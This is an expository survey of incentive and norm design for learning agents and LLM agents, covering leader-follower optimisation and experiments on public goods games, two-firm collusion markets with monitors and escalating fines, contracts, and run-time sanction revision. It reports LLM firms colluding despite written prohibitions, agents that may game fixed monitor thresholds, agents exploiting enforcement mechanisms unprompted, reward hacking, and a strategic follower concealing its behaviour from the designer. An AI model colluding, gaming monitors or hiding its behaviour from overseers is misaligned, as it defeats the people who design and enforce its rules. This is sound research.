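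Training the leader and the followers together takes less computation. The AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues at Salesforce presented in 2020, used this approach to set taxes, training a simulated planner alongside simulated workers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a more recent method in which a simulated government sets taxes for a varied population. The method holds the government's policy fixed while the individuals train until they are close to a best response. It then holds the individuals fixed while it improves the policy, and repeats. Because individuals respond to the population as a whole instead of to each other separately, the researchers could simulate 1,000 followers, compared with 100 in an earlier study in the same simulator.

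In the simulator, the learned policy produced about four times the output per person of a tax schedule based on a standard economic formula, and 19 times that of the 2022 US federal income tax. No plausible tax reform would multiply a country's output by 19, so the figures are probably better evidence about the simulator than about taxation.

Alternating updates between leader and followers can also fail if the leader's step ignores how the followers will react. In the inspection example, a designer who sees an agent complying stops inspecting. The agent then learns to violate, the designer learns to inspect every time, the agent learns to comply, and the cycle starts again. Smaller steps dampen the cycle, but a designer who treats the agent as fixed at every step can at best reach the simultaneous equilibrium, worth −8, rather than the −0.8 available through commitment.

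### Differentiating through the response

To avoid this, the designer can calculate how the followers' behaviour will shift when a norm changes slightly. Suppose a driver who parks illegally for x hours gains 4x − x² and pays a fine of t per hour. The driver's best response is x = 2 − t/2. Each hour of illegal parking costs the designer 3, enforcing a fine of t costs t²/2, and the fines go elsewhere. The designer's loss is

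L = 3x + t²/2

At t = 1, a designer who treats x as fixed considers only the second term of the loss, which rises at a rate of 1 per unit of fine, so they lower the fine. But raising the fine also shortens the driver's stay by half an hour per unit, which reduces the loss at a rate of 1.5. The full slope is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the designer should raise the fine, and the loss is smallest at t = 1.5.

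The half-hour comes from the curvature of the driver's payoff, which is the single number −2. If a neural network with a million parameters controls the follower, the curvature is a matrix with a trillion entries, and the designer has to invert it. Wei, Han and Fu (2026) write in *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* that doing this at every step is often impractical.

Wei and colleagues avoid the inversion. Their leader pays followers for particular actions in particular states, and each follower plans in its own Markov decision process. They replace the requirement that every follower responds optimally with a constraint on the followers' total reward:

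(total reward from the followers' current plans) − (highest total reward they could get) ≥ 0

The left side is never positive, so the constraint holds only when every follower is doing as well as it can. The algorithm then adjusts the payments and the followers' plans together, using only first derivatives. Wei and colleagues prove that it converges to a stationary point, where no small change helps, and they test it in a small simulated grid world.

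The method finds a stationary point, which may not be the best solution. The algorithm also chooses the followers' plans, so it breaks every tie in the leader's favour and solves the optimistic version of the problem. In the inspection example, this gives a rate of exactly 0.2, at which the agent loses nothing by violating, so the designer would have to add a safety margin afterwards. The model also assumes that no follower's actions affect another follower, so it fits separate drivers who each face a fine, but not robots that have to give way to one another.

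Another shortcut is to learn a model of the followers from data. *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (2026) trains a model to predict how LLM agents will use resources under different incentives, and optimises the leader against that model. Because the incentive is an input, the model can predict different behaviour under different norms, which partly answers Lucas's criticism of policy forecasts. But its predictions are reliable only near the incentives in its data. If the data covered only inspection rates between 0.3 and 0.5, and everybody complied at those rates, the model might predict compliance at 0.05 too, and the search would choose the lowest rate available.

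### Clumsy, patient and undertrained followers

Agents that learn by trial and error still make mistakes. A common model makes better actions more likely but not certain. Suppose the odds of compliance are multiplied by about 2.7 for each 0.5 by which the agent's payoff from complying exceeds its payoff from violating. At the textbook inspection rate of 0.2, which ignores mistakes, the agent then violates half the time, and the designer gets −9.8 instead of −0.8. The designer's best rate against this agent is more than twice as high, at about 0.42. It reduces violations to about 1% and gives the designer −1.9.

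Patient followers cause a different problem. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) points out that several methods for quickly learning a leader's best strategy assume that the follower is myopic, meaning it thinks only about the current round. Suppose the designer does not know the agent's gain, so it lowers the inspection rate from 0.2 in steps of 0.05 until a violation occurs, then returns to the last rate at which the agent complied. A myopic agent violates at 0.15, where it gains 0.5, so the designer returns to 0.2, the correct rate.

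A patient agent complies at inspection rates of 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05, and violates only when inspections stop, which earns it 2. The designer then returns to 0.05 and concludes that this is enough, although the agent can violate again there and gain 1.5. The designer was misled because the agent chose what to reveal. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* argues that a leader can learn effectively even from a strategic follower. But it also describes an earlier study in which two strategic players know only the probabilities of the games they may be playing, and cannot always learn enough to reach their best commitment. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) also cites proofs that a leader may be unable to approximate its best payoff against a strategic or noisy learner. It aims only for a commitment that no small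 change would improve.

Followers can also exploit a commitment that the designer has specified badly. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* treats the reward given to a learning system as a commitment by its designer. It describes reward hacking, in which the system earns the reward without doing what the designer wanted, as the follower's best response to a flawed commitment. For example, if a norm fines robots for parking in an aisle but detects parking only when a robot is completely still, robots can avoid the fine by creeping along at walking pace.

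A norm can look strict and still have no effect on what the followers do. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a class of changes to an agent's rewards that leave its best plan the same. For example, if a robot is charged 5 for entering a zone and refunded when it leaves, the charge does not affect its route as long as it has to finish outside.

Searching over many norms makes undertrained followers more dangerous. Suppose one tax code would score 0.7 at equilibrium and another only 0.4, because it contains a loophole that agents take a long time to find. If training stops early, the second code may score 0.9 and be selected. A search over thousands of candidates therefore tends to favour norms whose weaknesses the agents have not yet discovered. The designer can check for this by training new agents on the winning system for much longer than during the search. It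 also helps to repeat this training from different random starting points. Each run may settle on a different equilibrium, and the lowest score is a rough substitute for the pessimistic solution, which nobody can compute.

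## What learning agents and language models do under designed norms

Designers can also test a norm on agents not trained for it. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can read the rules of a game and the record of earlier rounds in its prompt, then choose its next move. Its parameters stay fixed during the game, but its choices can change as the record grows. Researchers use such games to see whether agents comply when they are free not to, and how close their choices come to the predicted equilibrium.

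### Paying to punish free-riders

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven agents running on the same language model play a 15-round public goods game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group. With all seven agents in one group, each contributed token returns 1.6/7 ≈ 0.23 tokens to its contributor. Each agent therefore does best by contributing nothing, although the group does best if everyone contributes everything.

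Before contributing, each agent chose between a group without sanctions and a group whose members could afterwards use a second allowance of 20 tokens to punish or reward one another. Each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from its target, and each token spent on reward gave its target 1. The researchers gave agents the means to enforce a norm but did not set one, since they did not tell agents how much they ought to contribute.

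Punishment could deter free-riding cheaply. An agent that keeps its 20 tokens while the others contribute gains about 15.4 tokens, and the six others could take 18 from it by spending one token each. But each would rather leave the spending to the rest, like the monitor in Axelrod's game. If nobody punishes, nobody contributes, and every agent ends the round with 40 tokens instead of the 52 that full cooperation would bring. (Under the printed rules, this is an equilibrium only if both groups have at least two members. An agent that moved alone into an empty group could turn its 20 tokens into 32 by contributing them all.)

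The first four models in the table are conventional language models. The other five are reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Free-riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Choices of the group with sanctions | Free-riding | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 46.8 |
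| **GPT-4o-mini** | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 41.4 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 45.7 |
| **GPT-4o** | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 48.1 |
| **o3-mini (high reasoning)** | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 37.0 |
| **o3-mini (medium)** | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 |
| **o3-mini (low)** | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 43.7 |
| **o1-preview** | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 43.5 |
| **o1-mini** | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 39.8 |

These are averages over five runs, except that o1-preview and o3-mini with high reasoning ran only once. The agents running on o1-mini came closest to the equilibrium, and their contributions eventually fell to zero. The conventional models contributed far more than the equilibrium amount, much as people did in the 2006 experiment that the design comes from, where contributions averaged 18.3 tokens.

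The sanctions do not seem to explain this cooperation. People in the 2006 experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward, while every model rewarded more often than it punished. GPT-4o's ratio of punishments to rewards was 0.00, so its agents contributed two thirds of their tokens even though they were almost never punished.

When agents did punish, they sometimes destroyed more tokens than cooperation had created. Without punishment, the average payoff would be 40 plus 0.6 for each token contributed. (The reported payoffs fit this formula only if agents in the group without sanctions also received the second allowance.) Agents using o3-mini with high reasoning would have averaged 47.5 tokens without punishment, but they earned 37.0, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. A designer who scored only contributions would rank this group above four others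 that earned more.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also used GPT-4o to classify the reasons agents gave. Agents in groups where cooperation collapsed referred to Nash equilibrium strategies 32 percentage points more often than cooperative agents did. That fits their behaviour, though a model's stated reason may not be what produced its choice.

Punishment also failed to raise language models' contributions in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), which compares them with people in a public goods game of four players and ten rounds. The option to punish raised people's contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens, but it brought no gain among the language-model agents at any model size. Agents that contributed more received more punishment, which is the reverse of deterrence, and being punished in one round hardly affected how much an agent punished in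 the next. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), a study of language-model traders, reports that Li and Shirado found in 2025 that agents punish less when they reason. These experiments therefore give little support to designers who rely on the agents themselves to enforce a norm.

The cooperation of the conventional models may not have lasted either. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six more recent models in single-round social dilemmas, and all consistently defected, with or without reasoning. A single round gives less reason to cooperate than fifteen, so the two results are compatible. But a norm that works only because the agents happen to be generous may stop working after a model update.

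### A rule in the prompt and a rule with fines

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compares a stated norm with an enforced one. In its market, two firms run by language models sell the same two goods. Each round, each firm decides how much of each good to produce, and a good's price falls as its total supply rises. Each firm can make one of the goods more cheaply than its rival. The danger is that the firms divide the market, each leaving one good to the other, so that both can charge more.

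The experiment replicates a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, in which a good's price is 100 − Q/2, where Q is its total supply. Each firm pays 40 per unit to make its cheaper good and 50 per unit to make the other. In the Nash equilibrium of a single round, each firm makes about 47 units of its cheaper good and 27 of the other, and earns 1,444. If the firms collude by dividing the market, each makes 60 units of its cheaper good only and earns 1,800, about 356 more per round. A firm that broke the arrangement by also selling 20 units of its rival's good would earn an extra 200 in that round, but the rival could retaliate later.

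Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran this market under three regimes. The first had no rule. In the second, each firm's prompt prohibited collusion and market division. In the third, one program monitored the firms' output and market shares for signs of collusion, and another imposed sanctions, which started with a warning, rose to fines of 35%, 75% and then 100% of the round's profit, and ended with suspension from the market. Firms could earn credits towards lower fines by returning to competition, and every prompt included the firm's current status. The researchers tuned the fines in trial runs and fixed them before the main experiment.

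Each regime had 90 runs, 15 for each of six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The collusion score runs from 0 to 4, where 4 is a complete division of the market. It measures how much more specialised the firms are, and how much more concentrated sales are, than in the one-round Nash equilibrium.

| | No rule | Rule in the prompt | Rule with monitoring and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
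| **Average collusion score** | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| **Runs scoring 4** | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| **Runs scoring 3 or 4** | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| **Average total profit** | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written prohibition made little difference overall, and its effect varied by model. It lowered the average score from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms ran on Grok-4 Fast, but the score rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when both ran on GPT-5 Mini. Enforcement lowered the score in all six pairings.

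This fits the theory, because a prohibition without a penalty leaves the payoffs unchanged. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues base their design on the same deterrence condition as in the train fare example, with the gain from colluding in place of the ticket price. With the settings above, a 35% fine on a profit of 1,800 is 630, which deters a firm only if the chance of a fine in any round is at least 56%. With a 75% fine, a 26% chance is enough.

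However, the program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, with at least one sanction in 81 of the 90 runs. Sanctions would have been rare if the agents had settled at an equilibrium in which everybody complies. The firms may have kept colluding despite the fines, learned slowly, or set off the monitor while competing normally.

The experiment may also overstate the norm's effectiveness, because the monitor watches the same statistics that determine the collusion score. A firm that learned to keep those statistics low would improve its score even if it still avoided real competition. For instance, a firm gets relief from fines only if the sum of the squared market shares, a standard index of concentration, is at most 0.65. That limit lets the leading firm keep 77% of a good's sales, compared with 64% in the one-round equilibrium. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that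 agents may game fixed thresholds. The lower profits don't establish that firms competed more, because fines were deducted from them.

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* raises the related problem that a divided market does not prove collusion. Collusion is defined by firms punishing anyone who breaks the arrangement, so the study tests for punishment instead of relying on outcomes. Whether a rival retaliates also affects the size of the fine needed. If the rival never retaliates, a firm already earns 200 more by entering the rival's market and needs only better judgement, not a fine. If the rival does retaliate, competition costs the firm 356 in every later round, and the fine has to outweigh that loss.

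Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, report that misaligned agents exploited simple enforcement mechanisms to gain an advantage over competitors, although nobody had trained or prompted them to do so. Suppose, for example, that a platform fines any advertiser that another advertiser reports for misleading content. If a fine on a rival is worth 3 to the reporter and reporting is free, every advertiser gains by reporting every rival, including honest ones. A charge of 4 for each report found to be false would remove the incentive to report honest rivals. Ye and Steinhardt's improved mechanisms resisted exploitation in three simulated environments and penalised violations at a cost similar to or lower than that of the simple ones.

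Other researchers have started to reuse these designs. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) adapts the monitor and escalating penalties from the two-firm market to a marketplace. It also tests whether agents will pay to punish defectors or leave that cost to others.

### Contracts that nobody can break

Earlier experiments used reinforcement-learning agents, which have no written rules to read. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) lets such agents propose contracts to one another. A contract moves reward from one agent to another under specified conditions, and it takes effect only if every agent accepts it. In the paper's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the contract obliges an agent that defects to transfer 1.5 units of reward to the other. The arrows show how the payoffs change.

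| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 → −1.5, −1.5 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 0, −3 → −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

Under the contract, each agent does better by cooperating whatever the other does, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. Both agents accept the contract because it gives them −1 each instead of −2.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if only one agent makes proposals and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every subgame perfect equilibrium gives the highest possible total reward (full implementation). The outcome may be unfair, because the proposer can keep the entire gain. In the example, the proposer could add a signing fee of 1, which would leave it with 0 and the other agent with −2, the same as without a contract. The result fails if more than one agent can make proposals.

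The researchers tested contracts in five games with two, four and eight agents, and repeated each experiment five times. In one game, Cleanup, agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only if an agent cleans a nearby river. Cleaning earns no reward, so agents that learned separately reached poor outcomes. A contract that rewards agents for each piece of waste they remove gives them a reason to clean.

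In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents with contracts reached the best possible total reward at all three group sizes, as the theory predicts. In Cleanup with four or eight agents, a standard learning algorithm fell short, probably because the proposer was judging contracts before the agents had learned how to respond to them. This is the same problem of undertrained followers described earlier, and the remedy is similar. Christoffersen and colleagues first trained the agents on randomly chosen contracts, then let the proposer learn which contract to offer. With this change, agents did at least as well as a single central controller in nearly every test of the more complex games.

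These experiments do not test compliance in a norm designer's sense. Agents can still defect after signing, but they then pay automatically, so Christoffersen and colleagues write that there is no concept of "breaking" a contract. In the Prisoner's Dilemma example, the payment has to exceed 1 to make cooperation the better choice. If the system collected the payment of 1.5 only half the time, a defector would pay 0.75 on average, and both agents would defect again.

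Tewolde and colleagues have since tried contracts with language models, comparing them with three other ways of supporting cooperation: repeating the game with the same partner, showing players their partners' past behaviour, and offering a mediator. A mediator announces in advance how it will play for anyone who delegates the decision to it. For example, it could cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. In a Prisoner's Dilemma that gives each player 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, two players who delegate get 2 each, while a player who defects against a delegating partner gets 1.

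For each mechanism, they show that some subgame perfect equilibrium achieves the better outcome. That is only weak implementation, and it does not determine which mechanism works best in practice. In the experiments, which paired all six models with one another, contracts and mediators produced the most cooperation. Repetition was much less effective when partners varied. The difference may come from the bad equilibria that remain under each mechanism. Once both players have signed a contract with a large enough penalty, defection is no longer an equilibrium. With the mediator, mutual defection remains an equilibrium only because of a tie, since delegating is never worse than defecting. Under repetition, if both players always defect, neither gains by switching to cooperation.

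Tewolde and colleagues also let the mix of models in a population evolve under the replicator equation, and this selection increased cooperation under the four mechanisms. So in these experiments, agents that pursued their own payoff harder cooperated more, because the rules rewarded cooperation.

### Changing sanctions while the system runs

A designer who sets a fine too low can raise it later. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) proposes a program that monitors a running multiagent system, compares its behaviour with the norms in force and selects which norms to revise. A 2020 paper by Davide Dell'Anna, Mehdi Dastani and Fabiano Dalpiaz addresses how to revise sanctions based on observed violations. With this approach, the designer does not need to know the agents' payoffs in advance. Suppose a robot gains 3 by using a closed aisle and a sensor catches 40% of violations. A fine of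 5 costs the robot 2 on average, so it violates the norm. A program that raised the fine by 1 whenever violations continued would stop at 8, where the average cost of 3.2 exceeds the robot's gain.

But violations can have other causes. If robots enter the closed aisle because a fallen shelf blocks the open one, higher fines will not help, and the designer should change the norm instead.

Later research has tried to separate such cases. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an architecture that monitors agents, classifies their disobedience, and then chooses a response. It sanctions some violators but also records their violations as signs that the norm may need reform. It sanctions trolls without letting them influence reform. An agent therefore cannot avoid a fine by presenting its violation as a protest, though it could still hope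 to get an inconvenient norm repealed.

*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) describes a system that looks for sudden changes in collective behaviour, such as the start of collusion or hoarding. It estimates which agents caused the change, then adjusts rewards or alters those agents' policies, within a cost limit. An operator can adjust rewards for any agent, but it can alter the policies of only the agents it controls.

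### A fine that increased violations

Run-time revision relies on two assumptions that failed in a field study of day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, namely that a higher fine reduces violations and that a designer can undo a change that does not work. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, recorded how many parents picked up their children late at ten private centres over 20 weeks in 1998. From week 5, six randomly chosen centres charged 10 shekels per child (about 2.70 dollars) to parents who were more than ten minutes late. The other four had no fine. The six centres dropped the fine after week 16, without explanation.

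The table shows the average number of late pick-ups per centre each week, calculated from the published figures.

| | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Six centres with a fine in weeks 5–16** | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| **Four centres without a fine** | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late pick-ups doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended, but changed little at the centres without a fine. The standard model predicts fewer late pick-ups, since the teachers noticed every late parent and the fine made lateness more expensive.

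One of Gneezy and Rustichini's explanations still assumes that parents are rational and selfish. The original contract did not state what would happen to parents who came late, so they might have feared something worse than a fine. Suppose a late pick-up is worth 15 shekels to a parent who believes it carries a 1% chance that the centre will expel the child, which would cost the parent 2,000 shekels. The expected cost of lateness is 20 shekels, so the parent arrives on time. Once the fine is introduced, the parent infers that the worst consequence is a charge of 10 shekels and starts to come late. When the fine ends, the parent still does not expect expulsion and has even less reason to be on time.

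Another explanation is that the centres had two equilibria, one where parents are punctual and one where they are late. If one parent is late, a teacher has to stay anyway, so more late parents add little to the burden. Parents may therefore feel more reason to be punctual when others are, and the fine may have moved the centres from the punctual equilibrium to the late one.

The most famous explanation is that the fine changed a social norm. Before it, parents may have seen the teacher's extra time as a favour they should not abuse. The fine turned that time into a service with a price, and the price was low, since 10 shekels would have paid a babysitter for 30 to 40 minutes. To explain why parents kept coming late after the fine ended, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add another norm, that something once sold remains a commodity. The explanation based on fear of worse consequences accounts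 for both changes more simply, but they conclude that they cannot choose between the two from their data.

The study covers ten centres in one part of one city, and Gneezy and Rustichini do not claim that fines usually have this effect. They expect that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. How people pay may also matter. *Fines vs. Fees* (Teixeira, 2024) reports an experiment in which one person could take money from another. A fee charged beforehand reduced the total taken, while a fine of the same value afterwards had no significant effect overall.

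For artificial agents, the explanation based on information is the most relevant, because it does not depend on guilt or generosity. Any agent that reads a schedule of fines can learn the maximum penalty for a violation. A designer can limit this effect by announcing a severe final sanction together with the fine, as the two-firm market did with suspension. The explanation based on prices may matter less. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, calling the sanction a deduction, a fee, points or a punishment in the prompt made no difference to the language models' behaviour. This also suggests that language models are poor stand-ins for people when predicting reactions to a fine.

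### From small games to deployed agents

Companies have begun to use language-model agents to buy, sell and negotiate, but the experiments differ from that work in ways that affect their conclusions. In a game, the prompt states the payoffs, so the agent knows what it gains by breaking a rule. A purchasing agent told to find cheap office chairs may never consider forming a cartel. But it may have options the game lacks, such as sending messages to other agents or opening a new account after a suspension.

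Fines also work differently on real platforms. In the two-firm market, a fine lowers the profit that the agent is prompted to maximise. On a real platform, the company that runs the agent pays the fine, and the agent's behaviour changes only if the company tells it about the fine, rewrites its instructions or replaces it. A fine that works in a simulation can therefore fail in practice, though it could also work better if companies withdraw agents that cost them money.

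The models may also recognise the games. The Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game appear in many textbooks, so an agent may repeat a familiar answer instead of responding to the incentives. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues partly checked for this, in only two models, by changing the game's settings and telling it as a story. The main patterns remained.

The experiments are also short. Ten or fifteen rounds may be too few for agents to find a loophole that they would find over months, and newer models may produce different results. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* argues that researchers should evaluate a model together with the institution it works in, because individually well-aligned agents can still cause harm collectively. It proposes repeated tests that vary the model, task, group make-up and enforcement method.

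Failures in small games are stronger evidence than successes. If a written prohibition does not stop two firms from colluding in a simple market, a designer has good reason not to rely on one in a more complicated market, where collusion may be harder to see. If agents exploit an enforcement mechanism without prompting, other agents may find the same weakness. But a system of fines that works for two firms, three models and one monitor may not work for fifty firms that can communicate, because they have more ways to avoid detection.

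Stronger evidence would have to come from deployed systems, and the day-care study offers a usable design. A platform operator could introduce a fine in a random half of its markets, leave the others unchanged, and record violations before, during and after the fine. The operator should detect violations by some method other than the one that triggers the fines, so that agents cannot improve the result just by avoiding the monitor. The markets should not share traders, since an agent facing a fine in one could move its violations to another.
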